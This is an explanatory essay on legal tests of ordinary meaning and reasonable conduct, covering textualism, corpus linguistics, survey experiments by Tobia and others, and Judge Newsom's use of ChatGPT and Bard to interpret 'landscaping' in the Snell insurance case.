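# Can language models supply legal judgments of ordinary meaning and reasonable conduct?

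## What do courts mean by ordinary meaning and reasonable conduct?

Courts often decide disputes by reference to an imagined ordinary person. When a dispute is over the words of a statute or contract, judges look for their ordinary meaning, which is the sense a competent, non-specialist speaker would give them in context. When it is over what somebody did or believed, judges and juries compare that person with the "reasonable person", a hypothetical figure whose conduct or understanding sets the standard. Some judges and scholars have begun to put both kinds of question to language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether a model's answer could help depends partly on what the court wants to know, and that varies more than the common reference to an ordinary person suggests.

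James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, dug a pit in a client's backyard, drained it, built retaining walls around it and lowered a trampoline into it. A girl later fell from the trampoline and hit her face on the wooden board at its edge, and her family sued. Snell's insurance covered injuries that arose from "landscaping", which the policy didn't define, and his insurer refused to defend him. The trial judge thought that installing a trampoline was not landscaping. On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the insurer on another ground and did not decide whether the work was landscaping (*Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, 2024).

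The other case, *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), is a staple of American contracts courses. A Pepsi commercial of the mid-1990s showed a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet beside his school's bicycle rack, with the caption "HARRIER FIGHTER 7,000,000 PEPSI POINTS". Customers could collect points from drinks packaging, or buy them at ten cents each, and exchange them for T-shirts and sunglasses. John Leonard sent in fifteen points and a check for $700,008.50 and asked for the jet, which cost about $23 million. Judge Kimba Wood ruled against him. She asked what an objective, reasonable person would have understood the commercial to convey, not what PepsiCo had intended or Leonard had believed. She held that such a person would have seen a joke, because the boy was an absurd pilot, no school would let a student land a warplane, and the price was too good to be true. The Second Circuit, the federal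 appeals court in New York, affirmed.

### Why judges look for ordinary meaning

Textualism is the view that judges should apply what a legal text says rather than what its makers intended or hoped to achieve. It now dominates the U.S. Supreme Court's reading of statutes. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the Court normally interprets a statute according to the ordinary public meaning its terms had when Congress enacted it.

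One reason to follow ordinary meaning is democratic authority, since Congress and the President approved a statute's words and not the hopes behind them. A related reason is restraint on judges, who would in effect be amending statutes without the legislature if they could update old terms from imagination. A third is fair notice, because people arrange their affairs around the law as they can read it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feliciano v. Department of Transportation* (2025), Justice Gorsuch wrote that people may rely on the law's ordinary meaning and need not "speculate about hidden messages". The case concerned whether a reservist called up "during a national emergency" had to show that his service was connected with the emergency. Gorsuch considered how "an ordinary American" would approach the phrase and concluded that the service and the emergency need only overlap in time.

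These reasons are stronger in some cases than in others. No legislature voted on Snell's insurance policy, so the case for ordinary meaning there rests mostly on giving the buyer notice and holding both sides to the words they signed. Fair notice is also partly an idealization, because few people read statutes before they act. Nor does ordinary meaning fully restrain judges, since the justices split 5–4 in *Feliciano* over four everyday words.

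*Bostock* shows how such splits can arise. A federal statute of 1964 forbids employers to fire someone "because of" sex, and the Court had to decide whether that protects an employee fired for being gay. Gorsuch, writing for the majority, interpreted the phrase in parts. "Because of" ordinarily means "by reason of", so the test is whether the outcome would change if the employee's sex changed. Under that test, an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman attracted to men, has fired him because of sex. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, answered that courts must take the ordinary meaning of the whole phrase. An "American flag" could literally be any flag made in America, but people use the phrase to mean the national flag. In his view, few people in 1964 or since would call a firing for being gay a firing because of sex. The majority accepted that the employees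 would probably not have put it that way to their friends, but held that habits of conversation do not control the legal question.

Textualists ask how ordinary readers would have understood the terms at the time, a question that Macleod's *Finding Original Public Meaning* describes as "avowedly empirical." Yet both sides in *Bostock* claimed to have the answer. Evidence of how people talk bears directly on Kavanaugh's version of ordinary meaning. On Gorsuch's version, it can help fix the sense of each component, but the judge then reasons from those senses, possibly to a result that would surprise the speakers.

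### No vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, gave what is now legal philosophers' standard example of uncertainty about how a word applies: a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers automobiles, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that general words must have "a core of settled meaning" if people are to communicate at all, and that around this core lies "a penumbra of debatable cases".

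In this example, "the meaning of *vehicle*" can mean three different things. A dictionary sense is a general description, such as "a means of carrying people or goods". Typical examples are what the word brings to mind, such as cars and trucks. Application is the decision whether this particular object, in this park, falls under the rule. A baby stroller fits the dictionary sense, but Kavanaugh wrote in *Bostock* that no good judge would ban one, because people do not ordinarily call a stroller a vehicle. The Supreme Court relied on typical examples in 1931, when it held that a statute on stolen vehicles did not cover an aircraft because in everyday speech the word brings to mind something moving on land.

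Definitions and lists of typical examples don't settle borderline cases. In *Legal interpretation and AI*, Janeček and Sartor (2026) imagine a boy, Tom, who wants to ride his bicycle in a park where vehicles are banned. The guard argues from ordinary language that a bicycle is a vehicle because it carries a person. Tom can answer from the rule's purpose, since a child's bicycle endangers nobody and families are meant to enjoy the park. Janeček and Sartor consider ordinary language a universally recognized ground of interpretation, but it is one of several, such as technical meaning, precedent and purpose. It gives way when a stronger ground supports the opposite reading, and Tom wins in their example.

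How a rule applies can be uncertain even in a core case. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart with the example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, as Schauer recounts in the *New York University Law Review*. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. Textualists can partly answer this by insisting that ordinary meaning is always meaning in context. Similarly, in the insurance case, two people might agree on a definition of landscaping and on planting shrubs as the typical case, but still disagree about whether a pit with a trampoline in it counts.

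### The reasonable person

Reasonable conduct raises a different difficulty because its vagueness is deliberate. Lawyers distinguish a rule, which sets the conditions of compliance in advance, from a standard, which leaves them to judgment in the circumstances. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives the example of a grocery store with a spill on the floor. American law requires the store to take reasonable care, rather than making it liable after three minutes or any other set time. A rule is easier to know beforehand and to apply afterwards, but a standard allows a quiet morning and a holiday crowd to be treated differently. Under a standard, however, the store cannot be certain whether it has complied.

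Failure to take reasonable care is negligence, and there is a well-known attempt to give it a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss if harm occurs (L). Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

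B < P × L.

Suppose slip-resistant mats would cost a store $300 a year, and that without them there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of a fall that does $50,000 of harm. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50,000 = $500. That exceeds $300, so under the formula a store without mats is negligent. It would not be negligent if the mats cost $800. This assumes that the mats prevent every such fall. If they only halve the chance of a fall, they reduce the expected loss by $250 a year, which does not justify spending $300. The formula gives a clear answer once someone supplies the numbers, but people who agree on the formula can disagree about every number. Trial judges rarely give jurors the formula. They usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

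What other stores do is evidence of due care, often good evidence, but a court may still find the entire trade careless. Hand explained why in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Working radio receivers would have brought them the weather warnings, but most tug owners did not yet supply them. Hand held the tugs at fault anyway. Reasonable prudence usually matches common practice, he wrote, but common practice is strictly "never its measure", because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a cheap and obvious safeguard.

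### What people do and what they ought to do

*The T.J. Hooper* raises the question, common to all these tests, of whether the standard is descriptive, normative or hybrid. A descriptive standard depends on what people actually think or do, a normative standard on what they ought to do, and a hybrid standard on both. Scholars disagree about which kind of standard the reasonable person is. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025) cites Hand's sentence as authority for the descriptive view, although the part saying that common practice is never the measure counts against that view.

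Ordinary meaning, at least in the textualist version Macleod describes, is a descriptive test. Evidence that nearly all competent speakers exclude trampolines from "landscaping" would come close to settling whether the word covers them. Antitrust law's ban on "unreasonable" restraints of trade is a normative test, and Patel and colleagues point out that it need not match either common behavior or the public's view of fair competition. Negligence is best seen as a mix of the two, because jurors draw on what careful people around them do but may still find that conduct unreasonable. Ordinary people's use of "reasonable" seems similarly mixed. Patel and colleagues cite a survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia in which the quantities people called "reasonable" tended to fall between what they thought average and what they thought ideal.

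In *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, the court had to decide what a reasonable viewer would have understood from a commercial. Leonard treated this as a question about actual viewers and asked for evidence of how other people had responded. Judge Wood refused, on the ground that the existence of others who took the commercial for an offer would not make that belief "any more or less reasonable". On that reasoning, even a careful count of the audience would have been irrelevant. Other areas of law tie the standard more closely to the audience. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, asks how an advertisement aimed at a particular group, such as children, affects a reasonable member of that group.

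### Who decides

In American courts, the judge decides what a statute means. The judge also decides what a contract means if its wording is clear, but a jury may decide if the wording is ambiguous and the outside evidence conflicts. In a jury trial, the jury normally decides whether a defendant took reasonable care. However, the judge can grant one side summary judgment, a ruling without trial, when no reasonable jury could find for the other.

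Wood ruled against Leonard without a jury. Leonard had objected that a federal judge comes from a narrow segment of society, and that he was entitled to jurors who included members of the "Pepsi Generation". Wood replied that courts commonly decide without a jury how a reasonable person would have understood an alleged offer. Arbel finds this troubling because judges are seldom the audience for the messages they interpret and have little besides intuition to guide them. Arbel considers juries an imperfect remedy because of how courts select them and how the parties' lawyers shape what they hear. Some cases also have no jury. Hand's two famous opinions came from admiralty, the law of shipping, where judges generally sit without juries, and in England judges alone decide nearly all negligence claims.

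### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It is usually trained further to answer questions. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process is repeated an enormous number of times. Much of the text comes from the web. Judge Kevin Newsom, who wrote separately in *Snell* about whether such models might help judges, cited an estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT, was trained on 400 to 500 billion words. Later models have been trained on many times more.

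A language model produces an answer one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. The pick is usually random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same question can bring different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Suppose that after a question about trampolines the probabilities are 60% for "yes", 30% for "no" and 10% for "perhaps". At temperature 1, the program uses those probabilities unchanged. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking "yes" approaches 100%. The original 60% is a token probability, meaning the probability of a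 word at that point in a text, and it need not equal the share of English speakers who would say yes.

A model with only this first training continues text, and may follow a question with more questions, as a web form would. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with suitable responses. They commonly add training on human preferences as well. People choose the better of alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model toward answers that score well. After these stages, the probabilities reflect what the developers asked for and what the raters preferred, as well as the frequency of words in the original text. Many recent models also generate a long passage of intermediate reasoning before the answer, and the probability of "yes" then depends on the particular passage generated.

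The prompt is the text given to the model. A direct query is an outright question, such as what "landscaping" ordinarily means or whether installing a trampoline counts. The prompt usually contains more than the question. In a chat window, it also includes the earlier conversation and often standing instructions from the developer that the user never sees. Researchers can avoid the earlier conversation by using a programming interface, where, as Arbel explains, each session starts without any memory of the others.

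## What did corpus searches and surveys offer courts before language models?

Long before language models, judges looked for outside evidence of ordinary meaning, usually in dictionaries. A dictionary lists the senses a word can have, but it seldom helps a judge decide which one a particular statute or contract uses, and opposing lawyers can often each find a definition that suits them.

In *State v. Rasabout*, a 2015 Utah case, for example, Rasabout fired twelve shots at a house he knew a rival gang member occupied, and a jury convicted him of twelve counts of unlawfully discharging a firearm. He argued that he had committed only one crime. The prosecution could cite a definition of "discharge" as "to shoot", under which every shot is a discharge. Rasabout could cite another, "to empty of a cargo", under which emptying a gun is one discharge.

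The Utah Supreme Court held that each shot was a separate crime. The majority relied on the first dictionary definition of "discharge" and on the word's parts, reasoning that to "dis-charge" is to undo a charge of explosive. Justice Thomas Lee agreed with the result but not the reasoning. In his separate opinion, which FindLaw reprints, he pointed out that a dictionary's first definition need not be the most ordinary one. Some editors put the oldest sense first, and Webster's editors admit that their order is sometimes arbitrary. He added that the parts of a word don't reliably add up to its meaning, since a disease is more than a lack of ease. Lee concluded that the majority was left with only its own intuition about the language. He thought judges were entitled to use their intuition, but should say so and then check it.

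When judges don't explain why they chose one definition over another, their politics can also influence the choice. *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia 2020) examined how federal judges used founding-era dictionaries to interpret the Second and Eighth Amendments. Judges appointed by Republican presidents tended to cite the dictionaries for broad readings of "keep", "bear" and "arms", but for narrow readings of "cruel and unusual punishments". Judges appointed by Democrats cited dictionaries less often, and showed the reverse pattern when they did.

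### How a corpus search works

Lee's remedy was corpus linguistics, the study of how people use words by searching large, documented collections of real text. His search in *Rasabout* shows the steps.

Lee first chose the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), a collection of texts that at the time held more than 410 million words published or broadcast since 1990, divided equally among speech, fiction, popular magazines, newspapers and academic writing. He then searched for every form of the verb "discharge" within five words of "firearm", "firearms", "gun" or "weapon". The search program displays each match with the words around it, so a reader can work out what the writer meant. Lee read the passages, assigned each one to a category, which linguists call coding, and counted the passages in each category.

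| What the passage described | Passages |
|---|---|
| A single bullet, clearly | 12 |
| An accidental discharge, which Lee treated as one shot | 16 |
| One shot, inferred from the weapon, the circumstances or the damage | 15 |
| Several shots | 1 |
| Too little detail to tell | 36 |
| Something else (a patient discharged from a hospital) | 1 |
| Total | 81 |

Lee could classify 44 of the 81 passages as one shot or several, and 43 of those 44, or 98%, involved one shot. The percentage depends heavily on the coding. Single-shot uses make up 53% of all 81 passages, and passages that clearly mention one bullet make up only 15%. Lee counted 16 of the 43 as single shots, which favored the prosecution, because he thought it close to impossible to empty a magazine by accident. This assumption about guns is sensible, but it isn't evidence of how people use English. Still, no way of coding the passages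 gives Rasabout much support, since Lee found only one that described several shots, and even that one probably referred to a burst rather than a whole magazine.

The majority objected that Lee had set aside 36 passages. Lee replied that he had saved the search and that his colleagues could read the passages themselves. Chief Justice Matthew Durrant checked the results and found no flaws in them, but he too declined to rely on the method.

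Another common search produces a list of collocates, the words that appear most often near the search term. For "vehicle" in a corpus of recent news, the list includes "electric", "motor", "plug-in" and "armored". A collocate list is quicker to produce than a count of senses, but it gives the judge less evidence because nobody has read the sentences to see which sense each one uses.

### What judges did with the method

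American judges were counting uses of words before most of them had heard of corpus linguistics. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a person "carries a firearm" by driving with one in the vehicle. Federal law adds five years in prison for anyone who carries a firearm during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime, and Muscarello had a handgun locked in the glove compartment of the truck he was using to transport marijuana. The Court ruled against him 5–4. In the majority opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer cited dictionaries and then described a search of newspaper databases for sentences containing forms of "carry", "vehicle" and "weapon". He found thousands, and a sample suggested that perhaps more than a third referred to carrying guns in a car. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg questioned what the other two-thirds meant.

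Breyer's search terms are also a problem because they required every sentence to mention a vehicle. The search therefore could not show what people usually mean by carrying a gun when no vehicle is involved. It could only confirm that English speakers sometimes use "carry" for guns in cars, which nobody seriously doubted.

Judge Richard Posner had similar trouble in *United States v. Costello* (2012), where a federal appeals court had to decide whether a woman was "harboring" her boyfriend, who was in the country illegally, by letting him live with her. Posner compared the number of Google results for various phrases. "Harboring fugitives" had 50,800 and "harboring guests" had 184, so he concluded that the word implies hiding someone from the authorities. Lee approved of the aim but criticized the execution. Posner had picked the phrases himself and left out "aliens", the word in the statute.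 Google also keeps secret how it selects results, so someone else running the same search may get different numbers.

Better tools don't remove the need for interpretation, as the Michigan Supreme Court's *People v Harris* (2016) illustrates. A Detroit police officer assaulted a man at a gas station while two colleagues stood by. Internal investigators questioned all three officers, who could be dismissed if they refused to answer. All three lied about the assault, and a video later surfaced. A Michigan statute prevents prosecutors from using "information" that an officer provides under threat of dismissal. The court had to decide whether "information" includes lies.

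Justice Brian Zahra, writing for five of the seven justices, searched COCA. Among adjectives describing truth or falsity, "accurate" appeared most often with "information", and "false" and "inaccurate" were also common. He reasoned that if people regularly speak of false information, then information can be false. Justice Stephen Markman, in dissent, drew the opposite conclusion from the same corpus. People mostly use "information" without any such adjective, and he thought they then mean something true, which is why they add "false" in the unusual case.

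The counts fit both arguments. "Small" and "fake" would both appear in a list of words found near "diamond", even though a small diamond is a diamond and a fake diamond is not. The justices disagreed about whether "false" works like "small" or like "fake", and a list of collocates cannot settle that. The majority also pointed out that the legislature had written "truthful information" into several other immunity statutes but had left out the adjective in this one, an argument that did not depend on the corpus.

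Other courts have used the method with more confidence. The Idaho Supreme Court reported in 2019 that 88.4% of the uses of "disturbing the peace" in its search concerned a public, external peace, and treated this as support for its reading of a criminal statute. In 2018, a federal trial court in Washington relied partly on its own corpus search when it held that a regulator's definition of "rural district" was "manifestly contrary to the statute" (quoted in the Utah Bar Journal's *A Practical Primer on Law and Corpus Linguistics*). An appeals court upheld the definition the following year. Justice Clarence Thomas made the Supreme Court's first explicit reference to corpus linguistics in a 2018 dissent, noting that the phrase "expectation of privacy" does not appear in several collections of founding-era documents.

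### The case for counting and the case against

The main defense of the method is *Judging Ordinary Meaning* (2018), by Lee and Stephen Mouritsen, a lawyer who had been writing about corpora and dictionaries since 2010. They argue that because judges treat ordinary meaning as a fact about how people use language, judges should examine that use. In a later reply to critics, they add that a corpus turns guesses about usage into evidence that others can verify. In *Rasabout*, Lee compared the method to arithmetic, which everyone does in their heads but does better with a calculator. He also said that a judge should turn to a corpus only when the word has no technical meaning and neither the structure nor the context of the statute rules out one side's definition.

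Lee's colleagues doubted that judges were competent to do this. The majority called corpus linguistics a scientific field that belongs to expert witnesses, and predicted that it would burden the courts with rival linguists. Lee answered that judges have no training in history either, yet they investigate the original meaning of the Constitution. Durrant was concerned that neither side had raised corpus evidence, so neither had a chance to challenge the database or the coding. Lee conceded that the method works best after both sides have argued about it.

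A deeper objection is that a word's most frequent sense is not necessarily its ordinary meaning. Herenstein (2017) calls the assumption that the more common sense should control the "Frequency Hypothesis". Writers may use one sense more often simply because the thing it describes happens more often or makes better news. Newspapers report many more car crashes than canoe trips, so "vehicle" will usually refer to a car in a newspaper, whether or not English speakers consider a canoe a vehicle. Klapper, in *(Mis)judging Ordinary Meaning*, calls this mistake the "frequency fallacy".

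This objection is weaker in cases like *Rasabout*, where the court had to choose between the two senses of a verb that the parties proposed. The count was at least relevant to that choice, although single shots may also just be more common than emptied magazines. Counting typical cases reveals very little when the dispute is only about a borderline object, such as a canoe in Hart's park, because a rare use can fall squarely within a word's meaning, as a penguin falls within "bird". Researchers could instead collect passages about canoes and check whether writers ever call them vehicles, but writers rarely have a reason to call a canoe a vehicle, even if they believe it is one.

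Coding the passages is also difficult. Stanford Law School's *Justice Thomas Lee* (2015) reports a talk at the school in which Lee himself listed sample size and agreement between coders among the problems to solve. The usual safeguard is to have two people code the same passages separately, without knowing which answer helps which side. Lee coded the passages in *Rasabout* after forming a view of the case. High agreement between coders can still mislead, because if each puts 90% of the passages in the same category at random, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

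Finally, a corpus may not represent the public. Four of COCA's five parts consist of published writing, and the spoken part comes from television transcripts, so most of its authors write or speak professionally. The problem is worse for the eighteenth century. According to a commentary in Balls & Strikes, a website critical of the courts, the founding-era collections draw disproportionately on about six highly educated men. The choice of corpus can even reverse the result. Tobia cites a study of "emolument", a word in the Constitution's rules on payments to officials. In general texts from 1760 to 1799, the broad sense was 20% more common than the narrow one, which covers only profit from an office or employment. The narrow sense was 35% more common in texts by elite authors and 43% more common in legal texts. A judge who wants the ordinary reader's understanding should presumably prefer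 the general texts, but according to the study, readers would have understood two of the Constitution's three emoluments clauses in the narrow sense.

### Tobia's test of both tools

Most of this debate took place without any test of whether dictionaries or corpora lead people to the ordinary meaning. Tobia ran such a test, using Hart's vehicle example and the search method from Lee and Mouritsen's article.

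The first experiment had 206 online participants in three groups. One group received no help and said whether each of ten things, such as a bus or a bicycle, was a vehicle. A second group read a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something". A third group read a list of common collocates and nine sample lines from a corpus. For the second and third groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac", so that they had to rely on the material they were given rather than what they already knew.

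Only about half of the corpus group thought a bus was an ailac. Most of that group also excluded bicycles, airplanes and golf carts, which most of the unaided group accepted as vehicles. The dictionary group's answers were much closer to the unaided group's, but the test favored the dictionary group because nearly all of the ten things were vehicles. Tobia therefore added fifteen more things in a later experiment, including roller skates, a zip line and a baby carrier worn on the shoulder, and found that the definition led many people to include too much.

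The later experiment had 201 lay participants, 232 law students and 96 American judges. The three groups gave very similar answers, with or without the aids. The level of disagreement within each group was also similar, and each group split roughly evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle.

To calculate error rates, Tobia defined ordinary meaning by the share of unaided people who agreed on an answer. With a 50% cutoff, something counts as a vehicle if more than half of the unaided group say it is one. All of the unaided judges said a bus is a vehicle, but only 68% of the judges with corpus evidence did, so the corpus error for buses is 32%. Tobia averaged such errors over all the things tested and repeated the calculation with cutoffs of 75% and 90%. Another experiment applied the same design to 2,835 members of the public and ten words, including "weapon", "labor" and "food", with 25 things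 to classify for each word.

| Average error | 50% cutoff | 75% cutoff | 90% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with corpus evidence, "vehicle" | 30.3% | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| Judges with a dictionary definition, "vehicle" | 29.9% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| Public with corpus evidence, ten words | 41.9% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| Public with a full dictionary definition, ten words | 34.2% | 36.4% | 41.3% |

Tobia puts the typical error rate at 20–35%, though several of these figures are higher. The judges' error rates depend heavily on the cutoff. A strict cutoff limits the ordinary meaning to things that nearly everyone accepts, which favors the narrow answers people draw from a corpus over the broad ones they draw from a definition. The averages also include easy items such as cars. On the hardest items, the aids could mislead almost everyone. With a 50% cutoff, 81% of the judges with corpus evidence were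 wrong about airplanes.

Another of the experiments suggests why the two tools give different results. Tobia asked 82 people to rate how far each thing was a "prototypical" vehicle and how far it was "technically" a vehicle. The corpus group's answers closely followed the "prototypical" ratings (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match), and the dictionary group's followed the "technically" ratings (0.95). Tobia suggests that dictionaries may therefore suit rules that call for a broad, technical reading, such as a ban on "any and all vehicles", and corpus searches may suit rules that call for a narrower one, such as a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles".

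Tobia also identifies a "Nonappearance Fallacy", the inference that a word doesn't cover something because the corpus contains no such use. In some modern corpora nobody calls an airplane a vehicle, yet most lay people, law students and judges say it is one. Justice Thomas's argument about "expectation of privacy" has much the same form.

As Tobia notes, the error rates apply to someone who relies on the definition or the corpus evidence alone. A judge knows that the word is "vehicle", has read the rest of the statute, and could look at hundreds of corpus lines instead of nine. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often judges go wrong, but much better evidence against treating a corpus result or a definition as an answer in itself.

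### Asking people directly

Tobia judged both tools against the answers of people who had no aid, which raises the question of why a court should not simply collect such answers. Chief Justice John Roberts brought this up in December 2020 at the oral argument in *Facebook v. Duguid*, a case about whether a phrase at the end of a list in a telephone statute applied to everything in the list. He suggested that if the aim was to find the most natural meaning to an ordinary speaker, the most useful approach might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English.

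*Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes research in which scholars put statutory questions to ordinary people and compare their answers with the conclusions of textualist judges. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse propose a way to test whether ordinary readers follow the canons, the rules of thumb that courts use to interpret sentences. These canons include rules of the kind at issue in *Duguid*. Courts also have long experience with consumer surveys in trademark disputes.

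The clear advantage of a survey over a corpus is that the researcher can ask about the disputed case itself, even if nobody has written about it. It would have been easy to ask people whether installing a sunken trampoline is landscaping. But a poll of 100 would often be too small. For a random sample that splits about evenly, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a result of 55 to 45 would be compatible with a majority on the other side. A sample of 1,000 reduces the margin to about 3 points. Someone has to recruit and pay those people, and in a lawsuit each side may commission its own survey and hire an expert to attack the other's.

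Survey results can depend on how the question is worded, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. People may agree that an airplane is technically a vehicle but deny that it is a typical one, so a researcher can change the result by choosing which question to ask. Respondents might also answer differently if they read the whole rule or learned that a criminal penalty depended on the answer. A lawyer who commissions a survey has a strong incentive to look for the version that most helps their case.

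Someone must also decide how much agreement is enough. If 55% of people call a canoe a vehicle, it is not obvious that the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" includes canoes, and some scholars have suggested requiring a supermajority of 60% or 67%. The right threshold depends on why the court wants the ordinary meaning. If the reason is to give people fair notice of the law, a criminal court should hesitate to punish someone under a reading that 45% of the public would reject.

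For old statutes, the more serious limit is that nobody can survey the readers of 1964, let alone those of 1791, whereas a corpus of texts from the period at least contains their words. *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, Egbert and Lee 2023) therefore recommends that in some cases judges supplement dictionaries and intuition with both corpus searches and survey experiments. The collaboration is notable because Lee was the leading judicial advocate of corpus searches and Tobia had published the main experimental criticism of them. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses is more persuasive than the result of any one method. But the methods will often disagree, as they did about airplanes, and the judge must then choose between them.

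### How much is reasonable?

Surveys can also address standards of conduct, where a corpus is less useful because the question is how to judge a particular act or amount. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia 2018) reports the survey that Patel and colleagues cite, in which the amounts people considered reasonable tended to fall between those they considered average and ideal. The survey covered thirteen quantities, many of them relevant to law, such as the interest rate on a loan or the number of days a person should have to accept a contract offer. People put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal delay at 7 weeks, and a reasonable delay at 10 weeks.

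One can express that result as a weighted mixture:

reasonable = ideal + w × (average − ideal)

With these figures, 10 = 7 + w × 10, so w = 0.3. The reasonable delay lies 30% of the way from the ideal to the average. If people were only reporting common practice, w would be 1, and if they were stating an ideal, it would be 0. Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of the average and the ideal. *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (Tobia, 2026) finds that later experiments favor the same view. Those experiments count against the ideas that ordinary people intuitively apply a version of Hand's cost-benefit test or that they apply a demanding moral standard.

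The "average" in these experiments is what people believe is common, and they may be wrong. Few people know how long defendants wait for trial. If respondents overestimate the delay, they will probably tolerate a longer one, so a survey of what is reasonable can give the court an answer based on a factual mistake. A court could correct this by telling respondents the true average first, but the survey would then measure the judgment of an informed public, which may differ from that of an ordinary juror.

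## How have judges used language models so far?

A survey takes time and money that most courts do not have, and a corpus search takes some training. In 2024, while working on Snell's insurance appeal, Judge Kevin Newsom instead had a law clerk ask ChatGPT what "landscaping" means. He later published the questions and answers and explained why he thought other judges should consider consulting language models too.

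The models' answers did not affect the result in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), which the Eleventh Circuit decided on the basis of Snell's insurance application. He had ticked "No" when asked whether he did any construction of "recreational or playground equipment", and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. The court could therefore assume that "landscaping" was ambiguous, read it in Snell's favor, and still rule against him. Newsom joined that opinion in full and described his experiment in a separate concurrence. The concurrence binds no other judge and, with its appendix, is longer than the court's opinion.

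### The landscaping queries

Newsom had started with dictionaries, but they did not settle the question. If landscaping had to involve plants or other natural features, walkways and accent lights would not count, though he thought they did. If its purpose had to be aesthetic, regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement would not count, though he had once regraded his own yard and considered that landscaping. Yet nothing in the photographs of the trampoline looked like landscaping to him. He could not explain why, and he distrusted decisions made on instinct.

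The clerk asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer described changes to the visible features of land, made for looks or use, and gave planting, paths, fences and water features as examples. This was close to Newsom's own impression, which made him wary of accepting it. He then asked more directly, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT answered yes, it "can be considered a part of landscaping".

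Newsom put the same two questions to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard gave a similar definition, but its answer about the trampoline was that it depended on how broadly one defines "landscaping" and was ultimately a matter of opinion. Newsom thought the two chatbots' answers together indicated that Snell's work "just might be landscaping".

Bard's hedging could matter as much as ChatGPT's yes, because courts read ambiguous terms in insurance policies in favor of the insured (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). A court that accepted "it depends" as evidence of ambiguity would have had to read the term in Snell's favor.

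The models' definitions are weaker evidence of ordinary meaning than they look. Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia, which defined landscaping as "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT's definition began with "altering the visible features of an area of land", and Bard's used the same words except for "modifying" in place of "altering". Both models probably learned the wording from Wikipedia, or copies of it, in training. If so, their answers mostly repeat a reference work that one of the parties had already cited. That makes them poor evidence of how homeowners and gardeners use the word, and the agreement between the two models adds almost nothing. The definition is also so broad that it covers nearly any outdoor construction. Tobia's experiments found the same fault in a dictionary definition of "vehicle".

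### Newsom's reasons

Newsom's main argument in *Snell* is that if ordinary meaning is a matter of how people talk, a model trained on an enormous quantity of their writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads, should give useful predictions about it. For "landscaping", he expected the training text to include trade websites, do-it-yourself guides, news stories, advertisements and casual chatter. He also saw little reason to think that people distort their usage online in a way that would skew the data.

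This argument fits a model trained only to predict words better than it fits ChatGPT, which was later trained on raters' preferences as well. Newsom describes the first kind of training but not the second. Because of that later training, a chatbot's definition may reflect what raters liked as well as how people use the word.

He argued next that models can take account of context. They relate the words of a passage to one another, so they can distinguish the bat in an attic from the bat in a baseball player's hands. That is an advantage over a dictionary, but the landscaping queries gave the models little context. Neither query included the words of the policy or mentioned that Snell had also pruned trees, planted shrubs, laid sod and put in a sprinkler system for the same family.

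Newsom also saw cost and access as advantages of the models. His queries were free, whereas the online *Oxford English Dictionary* and the main legal databases charge for access. Litigants and ordinary citizens can run the same queries as a judge, which he hoped would make interpretation more democratic.

Newsom also thought that models could make interpretation more transparent. Few readers know how dictionary editors choose and order their definitions, and judges rarely explain why they chose one definition over another. He recommended that judges publish every query and answer, as he did in his *Snell* appendix. This is a good argument for disclosure, but a judge could disclose a dictionary search just as fully, and the argument does less to show that the models themselves are transparent. Newsom admitted that he was unsure exactly what text they were trained on, and Google had replaced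 Bard with Gemini by the time the opinion appeared, so readers could not simply rerun his Bard queries.

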